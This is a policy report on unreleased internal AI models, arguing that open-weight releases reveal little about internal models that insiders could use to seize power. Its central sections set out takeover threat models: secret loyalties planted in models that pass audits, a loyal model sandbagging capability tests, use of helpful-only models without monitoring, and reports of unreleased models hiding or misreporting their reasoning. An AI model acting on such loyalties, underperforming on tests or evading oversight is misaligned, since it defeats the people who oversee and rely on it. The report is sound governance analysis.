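# Unreleased internal AI models and the limits of open-weight transparency

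## What are internal models, and what is open release supposed to reveal?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often use a new model internally before anyone outside can use it, and some versions never leave the company. Staff use these internal models for work such as writing software, running experiments and preparing the next model. In an open release, a developer publishes the files that make up a model, and anyone may download, run and study them. Supporters of open release say, among other things, that it protects against a few firms or people gaining too much power through AI. That protection is doubtful if developers don't publish the models most useful for gaining power.

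### Weights, servers and the stages of release

The models at issue are neural networks, programs made of many layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The finished weights are the valuable part, because anyone with a copy and enough chips to run them can use the model or train it further for other purposes.

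According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and clean data, then spend weeks or months on pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. They then build a system around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The last step is deployment, either internal, for the developer's own use, or external, for customers or the public.

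In practice the stages overlap, and internal use can start early. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before launch. A company may then give a limited group of outsiders access before making the model available to everyone.

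Most people who use AI reach it through a company's servers. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the weights never leave the company. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call such a system a closed model, in which a hidden procedure turns input text into output text. The procedure may include filters, web search, more than one model, and a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's words. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, releases the complete weights, a description of the model's architecture and the code needed to run it.

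Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can alter the model in ways the developer never intended, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The same paper places all models on a spectrum of access, from systems reserved for a company's internal use to releases of weights, data and code together. Public debate about "open" and "closed" AI tends not to distinguish internal-only models from closed products. Outsiders can query a closed product but not download it. An internal-only model is much more closed, because its developer is already using it while outsiders cannot yet query it and may not know it exists.

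### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what should count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use almost the same wording but also require the system to be in operation, performing tasks and generating value, which separates deployment from development.

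Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for privileged tasks, even if customers can use the same model. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's own AI research, development or operating infrastructure. They include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, testing models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" because regulators who want to know how much freedom a model has inside a company, and who checks the model's work, want to know this about models on sale as well.

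The choice of definition can change whether a particular use of a model counts as internal deployment. OpenAI has reported that its research team used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Suppose the team uses one version for this the day before its launch and again the day after. The privileged-task definition counts both uses as internal deployment. The exclusive definition counts only the first, even though the same people are giving the same model the same access to the training run.

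The privileged-task definition also leaves out some uses of internal models that matter for the question of power. If a chief executive kept an unreleased model for personal use and used it to plan a political campaign or break into other people's computers, Stix and colleagues, and Kwon and Casper, would plainly count that as internal deployment, but neither use is on the list of privileged tasks. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer will very likely use any such model for privileged tasks too, so their definition will still cover it. They are probably right about the model, but a company that reported only on privileged tasks could describe the model's research work in full and omit its other uses.

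Charnock and colleagues propose a separate name, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can reach, and they accept that these carry risks of their own. This report needs a broader term as well. "Internal deployment" works best for any use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the model is also on sale, and "internal-only model" for one that only the developer can reach. Fears of an AI-assisted power grab, in which a small group illegitimately seizes political or comparable power, apply most naturally to internal-only models. They also extend to models on sale, because the version staff use may differ a good deal from the version customers buy.

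### How internal versions differ from products

Internal models differ most plainly from public ones in what they refuse to do. Before selling a model, a company trains it to decline harmful requests and adds content filters and usage rules. The company has less reason to do this for internal use, since the users are known employees and safeguards often reduce performance. Kwon and Casper write that frontier companies (those building the most capable general-purpose models) often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which follow instructions without the refusals built into the public product. Stix and colleagues likewise describe experiments with such versions as current industry practice. They also point out that a company has less reason to worry about its reputation when only its own staff use a model than when it sells one.

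Internal models may also differ from public ones in the tools they can use. A chatbot on a public website cannot run code on its developer's servers or change the software that the developer depends on. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other internal AI systems. Stix and colleagues consider the possibility that a company might let a model change its own weights, training or oversight mechanisms, or those of its successors.

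Computing power widens the difference further. Outside customers get metered access, while employees of a frontier company can use the clusters it built for training and serving models. This matters more now because many recent models perform better when they have more computing time to work through a problem. Charnock and colleagues observe that extra computation during use can make a model much more capable than its training alone would suggest. Two groups with identical weights could therefore have very unequal capabilities.

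Some insiders can also change whom the model serves by editing its system prompt. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who instructs the model always to act in that employee's interest. They cite a related case from a public product. In early 2025, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 reportedly told the model to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the report. Grok 3 had users outside the company, but only colleagues could notice a similar instruction in an internal-only model. There might be very few of them, since Stix and colleagues note that access can be company-wide or limited to selected teams or the leadership.

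How much of this happens at any given company is uncertain. Stix and colleagues call their own comparison speculative and say that no public evidence shows which tools internal systems can reach. Kwon and Casper write with more confidence, but many of their statements describe what internal systems can have rather than what a particular system does have. The strongest evidence comes from the companies' own remarks, such as those about Codex and Mythos Preview. These remarks show that companies use their models on sensitive work and have good reasons to configure them differently from products, but not how much the configurations differ.

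Uncertainty about internal models is part of the problem. Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders can learn about a released product because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults. Internal use produces none of this evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same contrast, noting that companies have become more transparent about external releases in recent years, while far less is known about the factors behind internal deployment.

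### The case for open weights as a safeguard

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, is the most prominent recent statement of the case for open release. It launched with 25 signatory companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic had not signed, but three days after the letter it published its own position, which stressed the danger of misuse and denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models.

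The signatories wanted to dissuade Washington from restricting open-weight models. A good part of their letter concerns cost, competition and national advantage, but it also makes an argument about safety and power. Closed models, they wrote, can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a small number of them leaves critical technology with a few providers. They argued that open weights would let many researchers examine how models behave, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that competition among many developers would keep the gains of AI from collecting "in a few hands". They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace. Many of these companies would profit from a plentiful supply of free models because they sell chips or cloud services, or build products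 on other firms' models, so their reasoning should be checked, though not dismissed.

Others without the same commercial stake have made similar arguments. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of a "digital feudalism" that would leave users "unable to meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control" the services they depend on. This warning combines two claims: that openness lets users learn about a model by inspecting it, and that it gives them a capability of their own to adapt and control. Supporters of open weights usually make both claims together, but they rest on different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

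The capability claim is about the distribution of power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has published a strong version, which holds that only measures that decentralise access to AI can reduce the risk of concentrated power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the milder point that open models let more people do research and development without depending on a handful of rich companies. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* describes open models as the "only counterweight" available to start-ups, educational institutions and businesses that want an alternative. The performance of open models gives this some support. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. A university that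 runs a good open model depends less on OpenAI, whatever OpenAI may have in-house, even if nobody at the university studies the weights. How much that independence would be worth against a group with a stronger model is a separate question from transparency.

The claim that open release lets researchers inspect models is well founded for the models that developers publish. Michaelov and colleagues asked which scientific conclusions researchers can safely draw from closed and open-weight models. With a closed model, researchers cannot be certain that they are testing the same system from one month to the next. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, on which scores shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Researchers also cannot tell whether an answer comes from the closed model itself or from the prompts and filters around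 it. With downloaded weights, the version stays fixed and researchers can run the model by itself. They can also study its internal workings to some extent, which is impossible through a chat window.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, complained in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that people who download a model still cannot see what its developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. He called such releases "open distribution" and wants developers to share training data and code as well. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree. They find that weights alone are enough to explain a model's inner mechanisms only in some cases.

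Landay's remedy would tell outsiders more about the published model, but not about a different model that the developer had kept back. The signatories of Microsoft's letter did not promise to disclose such models either. They asked the government for computing resources, shared research materials and freedom from premature restrictions, but they did not ask any company to publish its best model. A signatory could release a small model every month while keeping a stronger one to itself. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski writes that the most capable models are increasingly inside a small number of closed laboratories. He proposes a publicly supported research commons with its own access to advanced models and computing power, though he does not expect it to match the largest companies' budgets.

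The leading supporters of open weights mostly do not claim that published models will expose unpublished ones. Readers can easily get that impression, though, because the promise of transparency and the warning about concentrated power appear in the same texts. Open-release transparency is what outsiders can learn about a developer by examining the weights it publishes. It would work as a check on a power grab only if outsiders could learn something from it about the models the plotters would use.

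### The argument in premises

The case against relying on open-release transparency for this purpose has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Insiders who tried to seize power with AI would use internal models in preference to released ones. This could be true even where the internal model is no more capable than the product, since a helpful-only version refuses less and its use leaves fewer witnesses.
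2. The best internal models are ahead of anything that outsiders can use, by enough to matter. This is a factual claim about particular companies at particular times, and the answer may change from one month to the next.
3. Outsiders cannot learn from released weights what the internal models are able to do or what insiders are doing with them. The two halves could come apart. A published model might resemble its unpublished successor closely enough to support a good guess about the successor's abilities, and still contain no record of who is using the successor, or for what.
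4. Therefore outsiders who want warning of a power grab need something more than open release, such as disclosure of internal use or inspection by people with access to it. The conclusion leaves the capability claim untouched. It also does not guarantee that disclosure or inspection would succeed against leaders who were determined to hide what they were doing.

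## Why would insiders seeking power use a model nobody outside can see?

The fullest answer is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. According to the paper, this is hard today because even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and these people can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers would remove this check.

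Davidson and his co-authors name three things that would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where an institution replaces people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI, so nobody else can match their weapons, plans or hacking.

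All three assume AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published the work in April 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers. They would run in millions of copies and, in some scenarios, control robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years, but acknowledged broad disagreement.

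Davidson later said in episode 46 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, that he expected skill at strategy to come later than skill at coding. He pointed out that training can give a model quick feedback on whether its code runs or its mathematics is right, while a political plan plays out slowly in a complicated society.

### One executive and several generations of models

The scenario that depends most on internal models begins with an ordinary business decision. A leading company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. Nobody has plotted anything yet, but the company now has an AI workforce that will carry out harmful orders as long as they are legal. Forethought gives the example of an order to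 plant a secret loyalty in the next model.

The AI then takes over more and more of the research, and the people who used to do it leave. Before this, a chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model would have needed colleagues to write the training code, prepare the data and keep quiet about the test results. Now the executive can order the AI workforce to do it without any other human knowing. The workforce designs a new generation of models that behave well when tested and serve the executive at critical moments.

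That generation does the research that produces its successor and builds the same loyalty into it. The loyalty may also spread to many systems at once, because companies adapt one model for many jobs. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could design a loyalty to survive later rounds of training, so a whole AI workforce might descend from a few compromised systems. Eventually some of the descendants design or operate military equipment, and the executive can order them to stage a coup.

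Davidson and his co-authors also illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which the US government puts all advanced AI development under one man, Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves doesn't start out wanting to rule. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and he gets the idea of making every future system loyal to him from an AI adviser that only he can use. The story ends with combat robots around the White House. Though not a forecast, it shows how the three factors reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI inside the laboratory makes it easy to plant secret loyalties, which are hard to find for anyone without access to the best AI.

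Forethought uses "secret loyalty" to mean that a system works for its hidden master reliably and flexibly, including in situations nobody foresaw. A backdoor is narrower, since it is tampering that makes a model misbehave only when it meets a few rare inputs. Researchers had already trained models to deceive users about their intentions by April 2025, but Davidson and his co-authors described that deception as basic and easy to discover. They thought it would then have been very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. The scenario therefore depends on AI systems that can do research well enough to invent methods human auditors can't detect. This assessment applied to the models of early 2025 and needs checking again with each new generation.

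Until such AI exists, a plot would need people in particular jobs. Davidson told AXRP that the best-placed staff would be the ones who run the last stages of training, where a model acquires its personality and goals. They would want help from the colleagues who test for hidden goals, or at least access to the test code, so that they could teach the model to pass. He therefore favours keeping the two teams apart, though he admitted that he didn't know much about how the companies organise this work.

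### What happens inside the company and what happens outside

How much the internal model matters depends on who is seizing power. Davidson described to AXRP how a head of state might get an obedient army. In his scenario, tension with China is rising, the United States is hurrying to buy military robots, and the president insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders. Critics object that this would allow a coup, but the president has enough supporters to push it through. Davidson thinks this route could work by itself, without a brilliant AI strategist or secrecy.

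Almost all of that happens where other people can see it. The government has to procure the robots, officers and contractors work with them, and legislators and judges can ask whom they obey. The president's opponents would lose because they were politically weak, and knowing what an AI company had on its servers wouldn't help them much, so the argument about internal models is weakest here.

The case for using an unreleased model is stronger for secret loyalties, but only for the first half of the plot. Insiders would plant the loyalties within the company, in models that outsiders can't reach. Those loyalties become useful only when an army or a government uses the models' descendants, which a suspicious buyer could test. Forethought doubts that such testing would be enough. By the time a defence ministry examines a system, AI inside the company may already have done a lot of work to make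 sure it passes. A company far ahead of all the others may also be the only organisation with the expertise to check its own product.

A few people with exclusive access to a superhuman model could use it without releasing it. They could have it design weapons, break into military computers, or look for legal weaknesses in a constitution. Outsiders would see only the results, and might not understand them if they didn't know how capable the model was. Forethought adds that the group could instruct a secretly loyal model to deliberately do badly on capability tests.

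A plot that relied only on exclusive access to a model would be the hardest for outsiders to see, but Davidson is less sure that it would be enough to take over a country. When Filan asked him on AXRP whether a head of state could manage with nothing else, he called it "a lot less clear". He said the obvious use of such a model would be to ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, which means deploying them. Without that step, a group would need something like automated factories that produced powerful new weapons before anyone could react, and Davidson granted that this relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

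### What an insider gains from the internal model

Company leaders would have exclusive access to an internal model by default, as Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast, while a head of state would have to interfere heavily in the company's work to get it. Whether the leaders would use the model for a power grab depends on their alternatives: a rival's product, their own company's released product, or an open-weight model on private machines.

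The most obvious attraction of an internal model is that it can do more than the public ones. Forethought expects companies to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as military research and advanced hacking, from the public for safety reasons, and to release the rest after a delay. A delay of a few months may not matter much while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after that research is fully automated. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. His estimate is conditional on full automation and doesn't cover how likely that is.

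Insiders also have the computing power to get more out of a model. OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% on a mathematics competition for school students when it had little computing time per problem, and about 80% when it had much more. Senior staff influence who gets a company's chips, and Forethought points out that they could direct more of them to their own projects.

An internal model could also let a plotter avoid refusals and monitoring. A helpful-only version, which has no safeguards, would not refuse to help plan a coup. Forethought recommends that developers log and monitor all use of such versions. But Davidson and his co-authors also expect that a chief executive could demand access "without monitoring" by arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk. Using another company's model would be much riskier for a plotter, since every request would pass through a competitor's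 servers, and the competitor's staff would have no reason to keep quiet.

Insiders with a capable model may also need fewer people to help them design a secret weapon or plan an illegal seizure of power. Human accomplices might lose their nerve, talk to friends or go to the police. Forethought argues that a group with sufficiently capable AI could develop autonomous weapons without any human workers who might report it. Today's models can't replace a whole weapons laboratory, but this advantage grows as models become more capable.

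Some of these advantages aren't unique to internal models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can also avoid refusals and a provider's logs. If open-weight models were as capable as internal ones, an insider who wanted a discreet adviser could use either. The company's larger supply of computing power would still be an advantage, and so would the internal model's role in the company's research, because a loyalty can pass to later models only through the models that build them. Apart from planting loyalties, then, insiders would prefer internal models mostly because they are more capable.

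### Why nobody might notice

Stix and colleagues raise a similar concern in their work on governance. The tightest restriction they list for an internal model gives access only to the chief executive, excluding even the board. A company could have an innocent reason to limit access almost this tightly, since a valuable model's secrets are more likely to leak to competitors when more people use it. In their main scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model. These insiders needn't intend any harm at first. They might use the model for the company's benefit, then for purposes slightly outside its business, and only gradually for their own.

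They argue that this could be hidden from outsiders by an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that capabilities leap ahead. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. If the gains came from better software on existing machines, there might be no construction to watch.

Stix and colleagues give a simple calculation to show how fast this could go. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that an internal model raises the yearly improvement to nine times. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains multiply, the rate only doubles. Tripling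 it would mean a factor of 27 a year and would cut the time to four months. Either way, they assume the speed-up, so the calculation isn't evidence that it will happen.

They worry that insiders would be hard to constrain as well as hard to detect. Regulators work slowly, and a trade union has little leverage over a company whose workers are mostly AI systems. A company might also gain power without anyone seizing it, if a government came to depend on its models for intelligence or military planning and the company's leaders ended up with a say in decisions that belong to elected politicians. Even with no plot to uncover, outsiders would want to know how much the government relied on a system they couldn't examine.

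Stix and colleagues cite Davidson's research for the claim that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, so their agreement with Forethought isn't independent confirmation. If progress turns out to need many more chips, the buildup of chips would give outsiders one useful signal, but they still wouldn't know who was using the chips or for what.

### Would rivals, armies and staff get in the way?

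Filan asked on AXRP why weapons manufacturers haven't used their own products to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case where they had, and he gave two reasons. A fighter plane needs a pilot, who is trained by the air force and committed to the law, and a modern army buys from many suppliers, who would all have to conspire. He thinks AI could weaken both protections, if autonomous weapons need no pilot and if one or two companies supply the AI behind all of them.

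That second condition is open to dispute. Where several companies have AI of similar strength, none has exclusive access to the best AI, and Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project. Davidson and his co-authors still expect the number of leaders to shrink, because costs are rising, the first company to automate its research may pull away, and governments may merge projects for security. They also give reasons to doubt this. In the data they used, the costliest models came from only four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a company with less computing power could come close to the leaders, and thieves may steal weights. They consider these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration, but their argument doesn't show that concentration is inevitable.

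Davidson thinks that having even two independent companies would help a good deal. He told AXRP that each could use its own AI to check the other's for secret loyalties, and that an army could let one company's system control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. This seems a good answer to the problem of secretly loyal weapons, but a less complete one for internal models, because a company can only check models it can access, and its rival has strong commercial reasons not to share unreleased work.

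Nobody can use a chatbot, however clever, to seize a country without force or the consent of those who have it. Davidson suggested on AXRP that 10% of an army's AI systems might be enough if the other 90% responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. He draws on *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince everyone that everyone else has already accepted the new government, which is why they capture radio stations and announce that they have won. A minority can succeed if the majority doesn't know its own strength.

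If a tenth of military AI systems were loyal to people attempting a coup, the outcome would depend heavily on whether the rest resisted. Historical coups show that small forces can win against uncertain opponents, and human soldiers hesitate because they can't safely ask one another what they think. Military AI need not have this uncertainty, because its designers could decide in advance how it should respond to an illegal order or a sudden change of government. If most systems actively resisted, the loyal tenth would be badly outnumbered.

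The new rulers would also have to keep the country running. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were dissatisfied with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. AI that can do every job could replace them by definition, but AI that is superhuman at hacking and still can't run a hospital or repair a power line would be much less able to.

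Davidson told AXRP that he would expect an automated army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which would control different equipment and interact in complicated ways. A disloyal model would have to help design these systems so that the person it secretly served could control all of them, while contractors reviewed the designs and the military looked for foreign sabotage. He conceded that this "might just turn out not to be doable".

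Employees are probably the best protection against a coup at present. Davidson said that if a company told its employees to keep quiet about one, somebody would talk, even while still working there. But he argues that automation removes this protection by replacing the employees. Until then, a plot needs either very few helpers or helpers who don't understand what they are helping with. An internal model makes it easier to use unwitting helpers, because an order to retrain a model for "research" might look routine to the person who carries it out.

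A secret loyalty could be discovered even after the staff have gone. If someone has kept a copy of the weights, a researcher with a better test might find out five years later what the company did. Training data records could also reveal it, as could outside users, who try all sorts of things on a product. Davidson told AXRP that, for much of an intelligence explosion, plotters might conclude that they would get caught. A president who publicly demands loyal robots doesn't run that risk, which Davidson gave as a reason why a coup by a company might be less likely than one by a head of state. The risk of discovery also gives company plotters a motive to keep the compromised weights locked away or to destroy them.

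Filan suggested that executives might also be deterred by doubts about the model's loyalty. An executive who can give a model a secret loyalty has shown that models can hide their goals, so they ought to wonder whether this one is really loyal to them. Even a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to an AI with its own goals might dissuade someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson answered that the company could use tests the model hadn't learned to pass, and that adding a secret loyalty wouldn't necessarily put off executives who were willing to sell a model despite such a risk. But he accepted that plotters would have to get their model into the army faster than they otherwise would, and that a real fear of losing control would make them hesitate.

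### Could a small group manage with a released model?

A group could do serious harm without a secret model. It might use a released one, especially an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, to attack computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. On AXRP, Davidson said he was more concerned about AI-enabled coups than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. His main reasons were that many people want more power but few want to kill everyone, and that a person who gains control of a state can use it to stay in power.

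Whether a small group could use AI to take over a country depends largely on whether others have the same tools. If everyone had them, Forethought argues, people could keep one another in check and a small group would still struggle to win. This is the best argument for sharing AI widely, and Davidson and his co-authors want companies to publish most capabilities, including strategic advice. They would share military research only with trusted bodies under supervision. If coups were the only concern, it would be better to publish that research too, but doing so would help terrorists and hostile states.

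A coup using public tools is still possible. Army officers who command troops, or a president who controls the courts, could get useful advice from a model that anyone can download. They would have less need of a technical advantage because they already have other kinds of power. The claim about internal models applies best to people who control servers but not troops, such as the leaders of an AI company.

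On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was more doubtful that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested giving each of these two steps a 40% chance, which alone multiply to 16%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since a coup could come from the government as well as from a company. The estimate covers both, so it can't be read as the chance that insiders will seize power with a model they have kept to themselves.

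## How far ahead of released models are the internal ones?

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how far ahead the internal models are, and the lead changes whenever a company finishes or releases a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the dates when staff and customers could first use a model, from test scores, and from published work that a company produced with an unreleased model.

### Dates and test scores

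Dates are the simplest evidence, but the length of a delay depends on where the count begins. Stix and colleagues say OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before launching it in March 2023. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count from the end of pre-training and get about seven months. For o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, they count ten months, from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Q* may have been much weaker at that point than the finished o1, so the ten months probably measure how long OpenAI kept a method secret more than how long it held back a finished model.

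Even if a company delays the release of every model by the same amount, its internal lead grows between releases. Suppose staff get each model three months before the public does, and the company releases a new one every two months. On release day, customers get a model that staff first had three months earlier. On the day before the next release, customers are still using that model, which staff first had nearly five months earlier.

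Test scores can show how far ahead internal models are in ability rather than in time. The most useful common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch can only score models that have enough public results, so the index usually leaves out models that companies keep internal.

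### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary of its system card, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. News of the model leaked in March. On 7 April Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in test scores in its *System Card* (2026), but it gave access only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser that the software's makers didn't know about. The only earlier model he could think of that its developer had at first withheld from the public altogether was OpenAI's GPT-2.

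The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Outsiders waited six weeks for test results and limited access, and about three and a half months for a comparable model that anyone could use. The second figure is approximate because Fable 5 was newer than the version staff had in February and may have been better.

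Epoch AI's scores allow a rough guess at the size of this lead. Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's list of record-holders, but Fable 5 does, at 162.5. Anthropic's best public model on 24 February was Claude Opus 4.6, at 155.0. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's staff had a model 7.5 points ahead of the best one available to customers, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. An early version of Mythos Preview could well have been weaker, and the margin of error on Fable 5's score alone is about three points either way.

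The lead over the whole market was shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro to paying customers on 23 April, two months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. It scored 161.7 on Epoch's index, nearly as high as Fable 5. But an average over many subjects can hide a large lead in one of them, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

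In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased research model behind that claim and warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

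On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He credited Claude with the crucial steps but didn't name the version. Mills (2026) identified it as an unreleased "research" version in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an investigation for the news site Axios.

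The proof has held up well so far. Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People still had to confirm that the code correctly stated the Riemann Hypothesis and used no hidden assumptions. Hindustan Times expected this to take weeks, but it took about a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and on formal mathematics written in it, certified the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checkers over its 17 million lines.

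Mathematicians do not yet have a readable version of the claimed proof. The machine-written draft exceeds 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

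The work took around six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*, and Alpöge dates the discovery to 15 November. If he used the same version of Claude throughout, Anthropic's staff had it by early October. Its lead over the public versions is harder to judge. Alpöge steered the research, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, and nobody has reported what a public model would do with the same guidance and computing time. Companies also publish their successes and choose when to do so. Because Anthropic was about to list its shares, Alpöge asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, and the announcement came the day after trading began.

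A lead in mathematics also may not carry over to the abilities that matter most for seizing power. If Davidson is right that AI will develop strategic ability later than skills with quick feedback, an internal model could be far ahead in number theory but only slightly ahead in strategy or persuasion.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, has produced no such public results. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

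| Model | Inside the company | Outside the company | Delay | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pre-training finished about August 2022 | Released March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Q* project existed by November 2023 | First version released September 2024 | 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in use from 24 February 2026 | Partners from 7 April; Claude Fable 5, of the same class, public on 9 June | 6 weeks; 3.5 months | hugobowne; Epoch AI |
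| OpenAI's research model | In use by September 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | About 8 weeks or more | Hindustan Times; Mills |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests by September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release | Unknown | Reuters |
| Research version of Claude | Probably in use by early October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 6 weeks | Business Today; Mills |

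These cases are not a fair sample. They became public only because a company announced a result or eventually released the model, or because someone leaked information.

### What employees told Axios

Mills published her report on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it.

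Some of her sources believed researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

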